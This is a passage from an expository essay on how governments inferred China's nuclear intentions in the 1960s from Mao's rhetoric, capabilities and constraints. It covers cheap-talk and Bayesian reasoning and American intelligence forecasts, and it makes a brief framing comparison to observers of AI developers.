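# Judging a new power's intentions from its words, capabilities and constraints: China's bomb and the AI race

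## What it means to judge a newcomer's intentions

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, at the Lop Nur test site in western China, and became the fifth state with nuclear weapons. Many officials in Washington had dreaded this. Mao Zedong, China's leader, had spoken lightly of nuclear war, and *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to trace how President John F. Kennedy considered destroying China's nuclear plants before they could produce a bomb. Once it had the bomb, China showed a restraint that still puzzles specialists. It had perhaps 75 warheads a decade after the test and perhaps 151 in 1985, according to estimates cited in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010). Between 1964 and 1996 it conducted 45 nuclear tests, less than 3 percent of the combined American and Soviet total.

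China's restraint had limits. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought twice at Damansky Island, on their common border. Robinson concludes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that the Chinese side caused the first clash. So "cautious" describes how China handled its nuclear weapons better than it describes the rest of its conduct.

Whenever a newcomer gains the means to do great harm, other governments have to estimate its plans from its words, some knowledge of its capabilities and the little they have seen of its conduct. People who watch the companies and states now building advanced AI face a version of the same problem.

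### The Cold War setting

When the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, the Nationalists withdrew to Taiwan, where they came under American protection. In the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, Beijing and Washington confronted each other over small Nationalist-held islands near the mainland coast, chiefly Quemoy and Matsu. Mao ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during the first crisis. According to Burr and Richelson, the second crisis and the American decision to station nuclear weapons on Taiwan confirmed Mao's view that the order had been wise.

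The Soviet Union at first helped China with its bomb program. The aid agreement began to break down in June 1959, and by the time Moscow stopped its assistance, it had not delivered the sample bomb it had promised or any of the key components for a planned plutonium complex. This was part of the Sino-Soviet split, the quarrel that ended the alliance between the two largest Communist states. American intelligence accepted the idea of a split only gradually. A national estimate of February 1962, quoted in Ford's *Calling the Sino-Soviet Split*, gave no better than even chances that the two could avoid a definitive break that year.

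In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Kennedy had told the National Security Council that January that the main purpose of the negotiations was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. Beijing understood this, objected to Moscow's part in the talks and did not join the treaty.

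### Plans, reasons, means and words

An *intention* is what an actor plans to do. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) uses "political intentions" for an adversary's foreign policy plans, as observers perceive them, toward the status quo, meaning the existing distribution of territory and power. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (Rosato 2015) uses the term more narrowly, for plans about the threat or use of force over the medium to long term. Both usages distinguish intention from *motive*, the actor's reason for wanting something.

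Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, quotes Mao telling the party's Politburo in April 1956 that China needed the atomic bomb if it did not want other countries to bully it. An American who had read those words at the time would still not have known what China would do with a bomb. A state that fears bullying may keep a few weapons in reserve and leave its neighbours alone, or it may decide that it will be safe only once it has driven its enemies out of the region. Rosato argues that even a correct reading of a state's goals leaves its plans open, because a state that seeks security may pursue it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals.

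An actor's *capability* is the means it has or will soon have. For a nuclear power, these are fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), warheads, and the missiles and aircraft to carry them. In October 1964 China had a working device, but it had no missile able to reach Moscow or Washington until the early 1980s.

A *constraint* is anything that makes an action impossible or damaging to the actor, regardless of the actor's intentions. The obvious constraint on China was the threat of American retaliation. Others were Moscow's withdrawal of help and the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966–76, which left the Chinese army without the expertise to work out a nuclear strategy. Constraints complicate any inference from good behaviour to good intentions, because an actor that cannot do harm looks the same from outside as one that does not want to.

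*Rhetoric* is what an actor says about its aims and attitudes without committing itself to a course of action, such as Mao's remarks on nuclear war. Some of what Washington heard about Chinese attitudes was also second-hand. In March 1963 the CIA's daily bulletin carried a statement, apparently from a Soviet official, that Chinese leaders expected a nuclear war to destroy capitalism and leave Chinese survivors to build a new world. By then Moscow had its own reasons to portray Beijing as reckless.

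*Declared doctrine* is an official statement of when and how an actor will or will not use a capability. China promised on the day of its first nuclear test never to use nuclear weapons first. The promise specifies conduct, so other governments can at least compare it with what China does, which they could hardly do with a remark about survivors.

*Posture*, finally, is how an actor builds, stores, alerts and trains its forces in practice. China kept most of its early missiles in caves, and crews had to roll them out, stand them up and put them through a long fuelling process before launch. Its bombers sat without shelters and seldom went on alert. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute uses the word more broadly, to include a state's declared policy along with the forces and command arrangements that match it. For judging intentions, it is better to keep declared policy separate from posture,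 because the interesting cases are those in which they don't match. Posture also differs from capability. Narang (2009) argues in *Posturing for Peace?* that the posture a state adopts, rather than its mere possession of the bomb, can alter deterrence and stability. He examines Pakistan, which changed its posture in 1998 while India kept to a posture of assured retaliation.

### Three kinds of actor

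Yarhi-Milo distinguishes three types of adversary that an observer may think it faces. An *expansionist* state is determined to extend its power and influence beyond its borders. A *status quo* state wants only to keep its relative position. An *opportunistic* state would like the distribution of power to shift in its favour but does not actively pursue this. It may have plans ready for an opportunity, but it does not use them as long as acting seems to require large sacrifices.

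The opportunist is the hardest of these to identify. An expansionist is usually easier to recognize because it accepts losses that the others would refuse, but an opportunist under strong constraint behaves the same way as a status quo power. China was under very strong constraint in the 1960s. It had a handful of nuclear weapons and no patron, and American forces in the Pacific could answer any attack many times over. Its quiet conduct in those years was what one would expect equally from a China content with its borders and from a China waiting for the Americans to go home.

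Some American analysts forecast that China would be cautious without assuming that its aims were modest. In 1962 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, predicted that a nuclear China would stay cautious and rational while seeking gains wherever the risk was acceptable, which is close to a definition of the opportunist. A forecast that a newcomer will behave carefully can therefore be right even if nobody has shown that its aims are modest, but the two claims are easy to confuse once the newcomer does behave carefully.

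### Why a newcomer is harder to read than an old rival

By 1964 American officials had watched the Soviet Union handle nuclear weapons for fifteen years, through crises over Berlin and Cuba, but they had not yet seen how China would behave with the bomb. Even once a new nuclear state has a short record, that record is thin evidence and may be unrepresentative. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz 2009) compared how states behaved in militarized disputes depending on how long they had had nuclear weapons. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to respond to a military challenge in kind, and their opponents were more likely to do the same to them, but the effect reversed over time. Someone who judged a state's future by its first few nuclear years would therefore, on average, expect too much conflict. However, few states have ever built the bomb, so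 the average may fit any one of them badly.

The newcomer's forces are also unfinished. The posture of China's forces, such as the alert status of its missiles, later became some of the best evidence about its plans. In 1964, when the White House most wanted that evidence, the missiles did not yet exist. American analysts even had to guess at the bomb's material. They expected plutonium and learned after the test that the Chinese had used highly enriched uranium.

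A new power's aims may also change. Goddard (2018), in *When Right Makes Might*, starts from the premise that every rising power wants some revision of the existing order, so an observer learns little from finding a few demands and needs to judge whether they will stay limited. Limited demands may grow, and Rosato lists the usual causes: new leaders, second thoughts among the old ones, shifts in relative power, and new technology. The bomb may itself be such a cause. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* reports that pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons see more low-level conflict, though not more war, apparently because states expand their interests once they are nuclear-armed. This makes Horowitz's result less reassuring, because a newcomer may grow calmer with experience and still want more than it did at the start.

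Rosato concludes that great powers can never be confident that their peers have peaceful intentions, because only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force, and peaceful and aggressive governments alike have reasons to conceal them. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Even without confidence, a government deciding whether to bomb a reactor or sign a treaty can use much weaker evidence, provided it has some way to judge how far that evidence should change its opinion.

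### How far should a piece of evidence move an opinion?

Probability theory has a simple rule for this, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds in favour of one hypothesis over its rival before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

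Suppose a landlord knows that one new tenant in ten defaults on the rent, so the prior odds of default are 1 to 9. A new tenant then pays the first month's rent late. If 60 percent of eventual defaulters pay late in the first month, and 10 percent of reliable tenants do, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 6 to 9, which is a 40 percent probability of default. The landlord should worry much more than before, but should still think the tenant will probably pay.

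Suppose the tenant had promised, when signing the lease, always to pay on time. Nearly everyone promises that, including those who later default, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. Theorists call such a statement *cheap talk* because the speaker can make it just as easily whether it is true or false. Deeds can be just as uninformative. China's refusal to join the test ban looked menacing in 1963, and a China bent on aggression would certainly have refused. But a China that wanted a few bombs purely for defence would have refused too, since it had not yet tested one.

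The same arithmetic shows why an opportunist is so hard to tell from a status quo power. Both are likely to keep quiet when facing overwhelming force, so restraint is the strongest evidence when the actor could have got away with something. Suppose, using invented figures, that in the face of overwhelming American force an expansionist China had a 20 percent chance of keeping quiet for five years, an opportunistic China 90 percent and a status quo China 95 percent. Five quiet years would favour the opportunist over the expansionist by 4.5 to 1, but the status quo power over the opportunist by only about 1.06 to 1. If the United States then lowered its guard and the opportunist's chance of keeping quiet fell to 40 percent, another five quiet years would favour the status quo power over the opportunist by about 2.4 to 1.

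For this reason, China's small arsenal is better evidence of its intentions than the fact that it attacked no one. Fravel and Medeiros point out that China had enough fissile material for a larger and more capable force but did not build one. They attribute this in part to the beliefs of Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping, who saw nuclear weapons as tools for deterring attack and resisting coercion. They give equal weight to a second explanation, that the army lacked expertise and that secrecy and party discipline kept anyone from questioning the leaders' views. To the extent that the second explanation holds, the small arsenal is weaker evidence of what China planned.

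Intelligence agencies have tried to apply the rule formally. In August 1969, soon after the border fighting, American analysts weighed the hypothesis that the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's nuclear capabilities within a month against the hypothesis that it would not. Fisk's CIA paper, also called *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, used the question to compare Bayesian warning with conventional methods. In any such exercise, analysts can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent, so five reports of Chinese recklessness that all go back to the same Soviet diplomat should count as one.

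People start from different priors, which the formula does not supply. Two officials who agree on the likelihood ratio should still shift their odds by the same factor. Yarhi-Milo argues that decision-makers often fail to do this. Those who already distrust an adversary tend to read a conciliatory act that requires real sacrifice as a trick or a by-product of the adversary's economic troubles, and some do not revise their beliefs at all.

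The ratio is also open to dispute, because an act can have more than one meaning. Goddard gives the example of Prussia's move into the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein in the 1860s. Contemporaries could see it as a defence of dynastic right, as protection for German speakers, or as a first step toward dominating Europe. Each reading gives a different estimate of how likely Prussia would have been to invade if its aims were limited. Goddard argues that the other powers settled the meaning largely by listening to how Prussia justified itself. If so, a newcomer's words are more informative than the theory of cheap talk implies.

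## Threatening words: what Mao said about nuclear war and what it showed

Before October 1964 China had no nuclear forces to observe, so foreigners trying to predict what Mao would do with a bomb relied largely on what he had said about bombs. He had said a good deal over almost twenty years, to very different listeners. He plainly wanted the world to hear some of it, but the most frightening parts became public through people who had fallen out with him.

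### From "paper tiger" to half of mankind

On 6 August 1946, a year to the day after Hiroshima, Mao told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atomic bomb was a "paper tiger" which American reactionaries used to scare people. He granted that it was a weapon of mass slaughter, but claimed that people decide wars, not one or two new weapons. He was giving an interview, so he meant the remark to be published. China's civil war was resuming, the Communists had no bomb, and the United States backed the other side. In The Star's *How China used a 'paper tiger'*, the Peking University historian Zhang Jing reads the defiance as a tactic to keep up the party's morale when many feared that the Americans would intervene with atomic weapons.

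Beijing kept publicising the phrase. In November 1958, soon after the second Taiwan Strait crisis, Peking Review's *Mao Tse-tung on "Imperialism and All Reactionaries Are Paper Tigers"* (1958) gave foreign readers the first part of a collection of Mao's sayings on the theme. The editors said they wanted to reach the many people, in China and abroad, who were still in awe of the United States and needed more confidence. They also said that revolutionaries could make light of their enemies in general but had to give them full attention in every actual fight.

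Mao went much further in Moscow on 18 November 1957, about six weeks after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite. He spoke without a script to delegates from more than sixty Communist and workers' parties. Mao (1957), in *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*, guesses that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then calls that guess too low. Such a war would be very frightening, he says, but "it would not be that bad even if it were a half". In his view, the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover in fifty or a hundred years. He had argued the point with Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, and found him more pessimistic.

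The speech as a whole is less bloodthirsty than its best-known line. In the passage on nuclear war, Mao considers only a war started by the other side. Much of the speech is about steel. Mao gives ten reasons for thinking that the West is in decline, and concludes that the socialist camp needs fifteen years of peace, after which China may have overtaken Britain and nobody will dare to attack.

Mao afterwards edited the speech for publication. In his version, *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (Mao 1957), the same passages read differently.

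| Subject | Soviet record of the speech | Text as Mao edited it |
|---|---|---|
| Half of mankind dying | "Not that bad", since the enemy would have imposed the war | The worst case, with no verdict on how bad it would be |
| Mao's opponent in the argument | Nehru | "A foreign statesman" |
| China's wishes | China is ready to stop its construction work | China has not finished its construction work and desires peace |
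| If war comes | Try our forces first, then go back to building | No alternative but to fight to the finish, then build |

Mao cut the verdict, but in both texts half of mankind may die and the survivors inherit a socialist world. The changes show that he cared how the passage would read outside the hall, but a cautious leader and a reckless one would both have cared about that.

The Chinese text also explains what Mao meant by "paper tiger". He recalls that in 1946, when he called the bomb one, many of his comrades doubted they could win the civil war, and he worried about it too, though he kept his faith in the outcome. His rule was to despise the enemy strategically but take him seriously tactically, just as someone confident of finishing a meal still eats it one mouthful at a time. Communists who forgot the second half of the rule would fall into "adventurism", the mistake of fighting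 rashly.

The remark about 300 million dead is harder to verify. The day after China's test, UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964) reported a story that Mao had told a Yugoslav visitor in 1957 that atomic bombs could not kill all the Chinese, and that if they killed 300 million there would still be many left. UPI presented this as hearsay, did not name the visitor, and noted that Mao had never said such a thing in public. Beijing had been denouncing Yugoslavia's Communists as renegades since 1958, so the story came from a country with a grievance against China.

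In January 1965 the American journalist Edgar Snow, who had known Mao since the 1930s, asked him about these remarks in a conversation that lasted about four hours. Snow took no notes but later checked his memory against a record kept by someone else in the room, and he had permission to publish without direct quotation. In *Interview with Mao*, Snow reports that Mao called the paper tiger a figure of speech and agreed that the bomb could kill people. Mao did not remember saying that China would have a few hundred million survivors, but thought he might have, and he would neither deny the story nor let Snow deny it for him. He said that nuclear war would certainly not be a good thing and that anyone who had to fight should keep to conventional weapons. He also said that China did not want many bombs, because probably no nation would dare to use them.

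He had also read that American researchers on Bikini, the Pacific atoll where the United States had tested its bombs, found mice scampering about and birds in the trees, and he remarked that to the mice and the birds the atom bomb was a paper tiger. He seems to have wanted neither just to reassure Americans nor just to frighten them, since he did not disown the line about survivors but volunteered that a few bombs were enough.

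### Who passed the words on

Mao gave the interviews of 1946 and 1965 for publication. The Moscow speech was for fellow Communists, and it became a public scandal only when the Soviet Union and China quarrelled openly.

The Soviets had started earlier, in private. The apparent Soviet official behind the March 1963 CIA item also said, according to Burr, that Moscow had taken "extraordinary measures" to talk the Chinese out of the idea that their survivors would build a new world. The story made the Chinese look dangerous and the Soviets look responsible. On 1 September Beijing issued a statement against the test ban treaty that included Mao's edited passage. The Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) followed three weeks later and was sold in London as a sixpenny booklet. It compared the words in the conference record with the Chinese version and accused Beijing of obscuring their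 meaning.

The Soviet reply included further examples. Tao Zhu, a member of the Chinese party's central committee, had reportedly told a Czechoslovak journalist that in a war of annihilation the small socialist countries would have to put the camp's interests before their own. Another Chinese official had responded to the Italian Communist leader's fear that a nuclear war would wipe out Italy by saying that other peoples would remain.

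Moscow's quotation of the line about half of mankind matches the conference record that historians can now read, so Moscow did not invent it. But that record is a translation of what Mao said, so the exact force of "not that bad" depends on the interpreter's choice of words. Moscow had held the record for almost six years, and printed the passage when it wanted other Communist parties on its side over the treaty.

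Washington could see the motive. On 11 September 1963, Thomas Hughes told the Secretary of State in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability* that the quarrel had shed new light on Moscow's attitude, and that the Soviet leadership clearly opposed a Chinese bomb. Khrushchev took a close interest in the polemics. In *Comments of N.S. Khrushchev (Concerning a Statement of China)* (1963), he complained to his foreign minister and others that a draft statement on China had sunk to bickering, which was just what the Chinese wanted.

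The same year, the American columnist Stewart Alsop wrote of the "madness" of Mao, treating his remarks as a sign of insanity. If Mao was mad, the threat of retaliation would not restrain him, and the argument for bombing China's nuclear plants was much stronger than if he was sane and merely talked wildly.

Mao could be quite matter-of-fact about the bomb with colleagues. He made his April 1956 remark about not being bullied to the Politburo. In the late summer of 1964, when Chinese intelligence suggested that the Americans or the Soviets might attack the nuclear sites, he repeated, according to The Star, that the bomb was there to scare others and that China would not necessarily use it. He added that since it was for intimidation, it had better go off early. He sounds as if he wanted to have the bomb rather than drop it, but neither remark settles what he planned to do with it.

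Mao's mild statements were not always reliable either. According to the Soviet Government, he conceded in September 1958 that China did not need to produce nuclear weapons, which were very costly, since the Soviet Union had done so well with its own. But he had ordered a Chinese bomb programme more than three years earlier.

### When costless words still tell something

None of these remarks bound Mao to do anything, which makes them cheap talk. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a listener should not always ignore such talk. In their model, a sender knows some fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then acts. The sender faces no penalty for what it says. Both want the action to fit the fact, but the sender would like it to lean somewhat in one direction.

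In China's case, suppose the fact is how hard Beijing would fight over the island of Quemoy. We can express this as a number *t* between 0 (it gives up at once) and 1 (it fights whatever the losses), with every value equally likely. Washington wants its estimate to equal *t*. Beijing wants that estimate to be *t* + *b*, a little above the truth, because an enemy that overrates China's resolve is more likely to leave it alone.

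If Washington believed any exact number that Beijing named, Beijing would add *b* to the truth. Washington would learn to subtract *b*, Beijing would add still more, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. Coarser messages can survive. Let Beijing choose between two statements only, "we might give way" and "we would fight", with the first covering every value of *t* below some line *a* and the second every value above it. Washington responds to each statement with the midpoint of its range, so its two possible estimates are *a*/2 and (1 + *a*)/2. Beijing has no reason to lie if, exactly at the line, it likes the two estimates equally well. That happens when the estimate it wants, *a* + *b*, lies halfway between them:

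*a* + *b* = (1 + 2*a*)/4, which gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*

If *b* is 0.1, the line falls at 0.3 and the two estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. A China whose true resolve is 0.2 would like Washington to believe 0.3. Claiming that it would fight would push the estimate to 0.65, which is much further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so it admits that it might give way. If *b* rises to 0.25, the line drops to zero. Every China, however timid, then says that it would fight, so Washington learns nothing from the claim.

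Words that the speaker risks nothing by saying can therefore be informative when the two sides want roughly the same thing, but they become less so as the sides' interests diverge. Mao's interests and Washington's were far apart. Almost any Chinese government would have wanted the Americans to overrate its indifference to nuclear weapons. But even enemies share some interests. A warning that a particular act will bring war, like those Beijing issued over Korea in 1950, can benefit both sides if the listener believes it. Mao's estimate of how many people would survive a nuclear war contained no such warning.

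Mao's listeners in Moscow were allies, and they could learn more from his talk. His speech showed a real disagreement about risk. China said in a statement of September 1963, as quoted by the Soviet Government, that the dispute over casualties was fundamentally about whether to resist American nuclear blackmail or surrender to it. Mao wanted the whole camp to stand up to Washington more boldly, and Khrushchev was right to hear that in the speech. Mao was also asking Khrushchev to take many of the risks, since in 1957, as Mao reminded the delegates, China had only grenades and the bomb was in the hands of its Soviet elder brother.

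### Why a frightened state might talk this way

A nuclear threat works by frightening its target. If a government without nuclear weapons shows that it is frightened, its enemy learns that threats are effective and has reason to make more. If it seems unafraid, the enemy has to carry out the threat or drop it, and may prefer not to make it at all. This is true whether China wants only to keep what it has or means to seize Taiwan.

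Beijing's own explanations fit this account. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of the test, presented the bomb as an answer to American nuclear blackmail and pledged no first use. Specialists whose views UPI reported that week took Mao's "paper tiger" to mean that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but that no country would use them for fear of retaliation, so the American threat was hollow. On that reading, Mao was making a fairly conventional prediction about Washington.

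Mao also believed that bold words had worked for others. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, then stopped after the Soviet Union threatened them. American financial pressure on Britain probably did more to stop them, but in the Moscow speech Mao credited the Soviet threat and asked why powers with so much steel and so many cannons should retreat when faced with a word. Mao therefore had a reason to talk tough, whatever he planned to do.

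Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance, that China is reckless, meaning it would start or court a nuclear war, rather than cautious, meaning it would avoid one. Suppose also that a reckless leader has a 90 percent chance of belittling nuclear war in front of others, while a cautious leader of a safe country has a 10 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and such talk raises the odds of recklessness to 9 to 4, or 69 percent. But if a cautious leader who has no bomb and faces American nuclear threats would talk this way 60 percent of the time, the ratio is only 1.5, and the odds rise to 1.5 to 4, or 27 percent.

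Alsop interprets Mao's words as though Mao had led a safe country. But the 60 percent is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If talking like this seriously harmed China, a cautious leader would have done it less often. Lowering the figure to 30 percent doubles the ratio to 3 and raises the chance of recklessness to 43 percent.

Mao's talk of nuclear war may have harmed China by helping to persuade Moscow to break its promise of a sample bomb. Christopher Ford (2024), in *Nuclear Posture and Nuclear Posturing*, traces that decision partly to a growing worry that Mao was too hot-headed to trust with one. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the weapon was packed and ready to ship when he changed his mind.

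### The case that Mao meant it

Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, rejects the idea that Mao was only posturing. He describes Mao as having a nearly messianic view of revolution, expecting a nuclear war with capitalism sooner or later, and thinking it would not be entirely bad. He quotes Mao predicting that such a war might last three years and that the best outcome might leave half of the population alive, and the second best a third. Mao also predicted that the war would end capitalism and bring permanent peace.

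That prediction is more troubling than the Moscow line because of its audience. Mao made it in May 1958 to a congress of his own party, where no American was supposed to be listening, so a wish to deter Washington does not explain it very well. But the congress was also launching the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to industrialise rapidly, and he had good reason to embolden the delegates. His conversation with Nehru, which he told Snow took place in 1954, was also private, though he may have expected Nehru to pass the message on to the West. He described that conversation in similar terms in 1957 and 1965, and the simplest explanation for so much repetition is that he believed what he was saying.

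Mao believed that mankind would survive a nuclear war, but believing this is very different from planning one. Americans made the same kind of calculation. In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn published a table of possible outcomes of a nuclear war for the United States, ranging from 2 million to 160 million dead, and estimated how long the economy would take to recover from each. Kahn's critics thought him monstrous, but few foreign governments inferred from the table that the United States was about to attack. Such a belief does matter a little, because a leader who expects survivors may be harder to deter.

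The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward is stronger evidence than anything Mao said. Ford puts the dead at between 23 and 55 million. Mao had presided over mass death, so we cannot dismiss his talk of it as mere words. But the famine shows callousness, which is different from recklessness. A ruler may tolerate the deaths of millions of peasants and still be very afraid of losing his army, his industry and his hold on power, all of which an American nuclear attack would have put at risk.

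According to Burr, the CIA's daily bulletin reported in October 1961 that a Chinese foreign minister thought war would become less likely if more countries had nuclear weapons. China acted on this view to some extent in 1965 when, according to Ford, it suggested helping Indonesia with nuclear weapons. The two governments discussed terms, but nothing came of it. This was dangerous, but it also suggests that Chinese leaders thought nuclear weapons kept the peace by frightening everyone who might break it, which is hard to reconcile with a wish for nuclear war.

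Khrushchev, who knew Mao personally, told a Romanian delegation in 1964 that Mao was sick and crazy and belonged in an asylum. He believed Mao wanted a nuclear war that would ruin both the United States and the Soviet Union and leave China dominant. His acquaintance with Mao gives his opinion some weight, but by 1964 he was also Mao's chief rival for the leadership of world communism. Ford concedes that so little is known about Chinese nuclear thinking that several interpretations are possible. On this evidence, Mao probably meant what he said about surviving a nuclear war and was shockingly indifferent to casualties, but the case that he intended to start one is weak.

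### Khrushchev's missiles

Khrushchev, who thought Mao's talk was insane, was also bluffing. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch its first satellite that October. For the next four years Khrushchev told the world that Soviet factories were mass-producing long-range missiles, in one version like sausages. In November 1959 he told journalists that a single plant had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

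The Soviet Union's actual force of intercontinental missiles was tiny. Its first model was huge, slow to fuel and very expensive to base, and the country built only a handful of launch pads for it. Khrushchev's son Sergei later recalled asking his father how he could say the country was turning out missiles like sausages when it had only two or three. His father replied that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

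Many of them did. Fear of a "missile gap" ran through the American presidential campaign of 1960, and as late as June 1961 a national intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at 50 to 100. By September, analysts had studied more satellite photographs and cut the figure to 10 to 25. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. The speech ended the bluff, which had helped persuade the United States to build a far larger missile force than the Soviet Union's.

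The Soviet satellites seem to have impressed Mao, among others. In his Moscow speech, he cited them as proof that the West had been left behind forever.

Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet arsenal, and Mao may have exaggerated the losses China could bear. Their opponents could not check either claim at the time. The Americans eventually disproved Khrushchev's claim by photographing his launch pads, but they could not have learned from photographs how much Mao feared a nuclear war. They could, however, look for the missiles and aircraft he would need to fight one.

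## Capabilities and constraints: how American analysts forecast a nuclear China

American analysts had more evidence to work with when they studied Mao's weapons programme than when they studied his words. Burr and Richelson count two successful missions by CORONA, the main American spy satellite programme, before December 1960, and twenty-four between January 1961 and June 1963. Nationalist pilots also flew American U-2 planes over the mainland from Taiwan. The photographs showed factories, transmission lines and, by August 1964, a tower at Lop Nur that looked nearly ready for a test.

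The analysts still had trouble predicting when China would test. In February 1961 Air Force intelligence thought the test might come late that year. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, see this as an example of the service's tendency to exaggerate what adversaries could do. The Air Force did better in December 1962, when it dissented from a draft national estimate that the test would probably come some years after 1963, and predicted 1963 or 1964 instead. In late August 1964 the intelligence agencies, which wrongly expected a plutonium bomb, thought China would not test before the end of the year, but it tested seven weeks later.

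Photographs could not show what China would do with the bomb, so forecasters had to infer its leaders' behavior from the weapons China might have and the forces it would face.

### The alarmed forecasts

According to Burr, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, told the defence secretary in June 1961 that they expected a nuclear China to be more "truculent and militant". They also expected people around the world to fear that war had become more likely, other countries to feel pressure to come to terms with Beijing, and more governments to want to admit it to the world community. They wanted Washington to start preparing political, psychological, economic and military measures with its allies. The chiefs did not spell out what a more militant China would do, so this part of their forecast is hard to test.

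In August 1962 General John Cary of the Air Force wrote a paper on the military implications of a nuclear China for a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body under contract to the Pentagon. He thought the bomb would raise the risk that China would escalate a conflict to the point of using nuclear weapons. China might misjudge the balance of strength and act too boldly. Its few weapons would also be easy to destroy, which might tempt the United States to attack them.

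Even if Mao did not want a nuclear war, his government would have a reason to use its only nuclear weapons early if it expected to lose them in the first hours of a war, whatever it had planned beforehand. Cary's remedy was a regional American force "plainly capable of devastating" China that would not threaten the Soviet Union.

The last and most alarming forecast came on 7 October 1964, nine days before the test, when the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs, which handled the department's foreign policy, circulated some thoughts on China as a nuclear power. It predicted that by 1975 China would have intercontinental missiles and could destroy San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington. It also predicted that by 1980 Americans would have to consider the possibility of 100 million American deaths whenever a serious conflict with China threatened. Burr notes that these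 figures depend on the assumption that China's nuclear forces would grow rapidly.

The figure of 100 million is a worst-case estimate of what China could do, not evidence that it would attack. The office still had a reasonable point, since a president who faced losses on that scale might hesitate to defend Taiwan even if Mao had no plan to fire a missile. The paper also said that China was determined to become a world power, mainly by reducing American influence in Asia and the western Pacific. Burr allows that some readers may now find this prescient.

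In late September Walt Rostow, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Council, already worried that the office was exaggerating. John McNaughton, the assistant secretary in charge of the office, wanted embassies and military commanders to say that a growing Chinese stockpile would be an ever-increasing threat to the freedom of all nations. State Department officials feared that such statements would themselves frighten China's neighbours.

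### The calmer forecasts

In August 1962, RAND analysts forecast that China would remain cautious and rational, but they also wanted more American nuclear weapons aimed at China. They expected the Chinese bomb to strain American alliances and limit American freedom of action in Asia. In March 1963, B. F. Jaeger and M. Weiner of RAND followed up with a study of three imaginary wars. Two were over Taiwan and the Taiwan Strait, and the third began with a Chinese nuclear attack on American bases in East Asia. They found that if China used nuclear weapons against Taiwan, reinforced American nuclear forces in the region could reduce China's offensive capabilities to a very low level.

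The Nautilus Institute's *Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications of a Communist* (2013) quotes Jaeger and Weiner's comparison of having the bomb with using it. A Chinese bomb could create political pressure on the United States to limit its response to an attack. But if China used the bomb, the United States could respond in a range of ways, including nuclear attacks on China. On this reasoning, the weapon was more useful to China unused. However, the study measured what a war would do to China, and Chinese leaders might not have made the same calculation.

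In May 1963 the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research gave three reasons why China would avoid rash military action: its relative weakness, the risk of nuclear retaliation, and its uncertainty about Soviet support in a confrontation with Washington. The quarrel with Moscow, which made Mao sound more dangerous, therefore also made military action riskier for China. The bureau expected China to use the bomb politically, to earn respect, encourage revolutionaries and draw its neighbours towards neutrality. It also expected China to probe where the local situation and American resolve were both weak, while posing as a peaceful friend of Africa and Asia.

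Rostow took the argument a little further in July 1963, when he advised Averell Harriman, who was about to negotiate the test ban in Moscow. He argued that a small nuclear force is valuable and easy to lose, so China's wish to preserve one might make it even more cautious than before. Later that month Khrushchev told Harriman much the same thing, saying that a nuclear-armed Beijing would become more restrained and that whoever lacked nuclear weapons shouted loudest. Khrushchev had an interest in saying this in 1963, when he was playing down his quarrel with China and did not want to discuss joint action against it, but within a year or so he was calling Mao crazy.

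### Robert Johnson's argument

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on Rostow's council, wrote the fullest of the calm forecasts. He finished a draft of more than 200 pages in June 1963 and a version half as long that October, after working with officials from the State and Defense departments, the CIA and two other agencies. Burr and Richelson describe the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

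1. American forces could strike China, and for the foreseeable future Chinese forces could not strike the United States.
2. Chinese leaders therefore had to reckon with an American attack on their forces, nuclear or conventional, as a possible response to any major aggression.
3. By using nuclear weapons first, China would risk destruction. Johnson thought this "exceedingly unlikely" unless the mainland was under serious attack.
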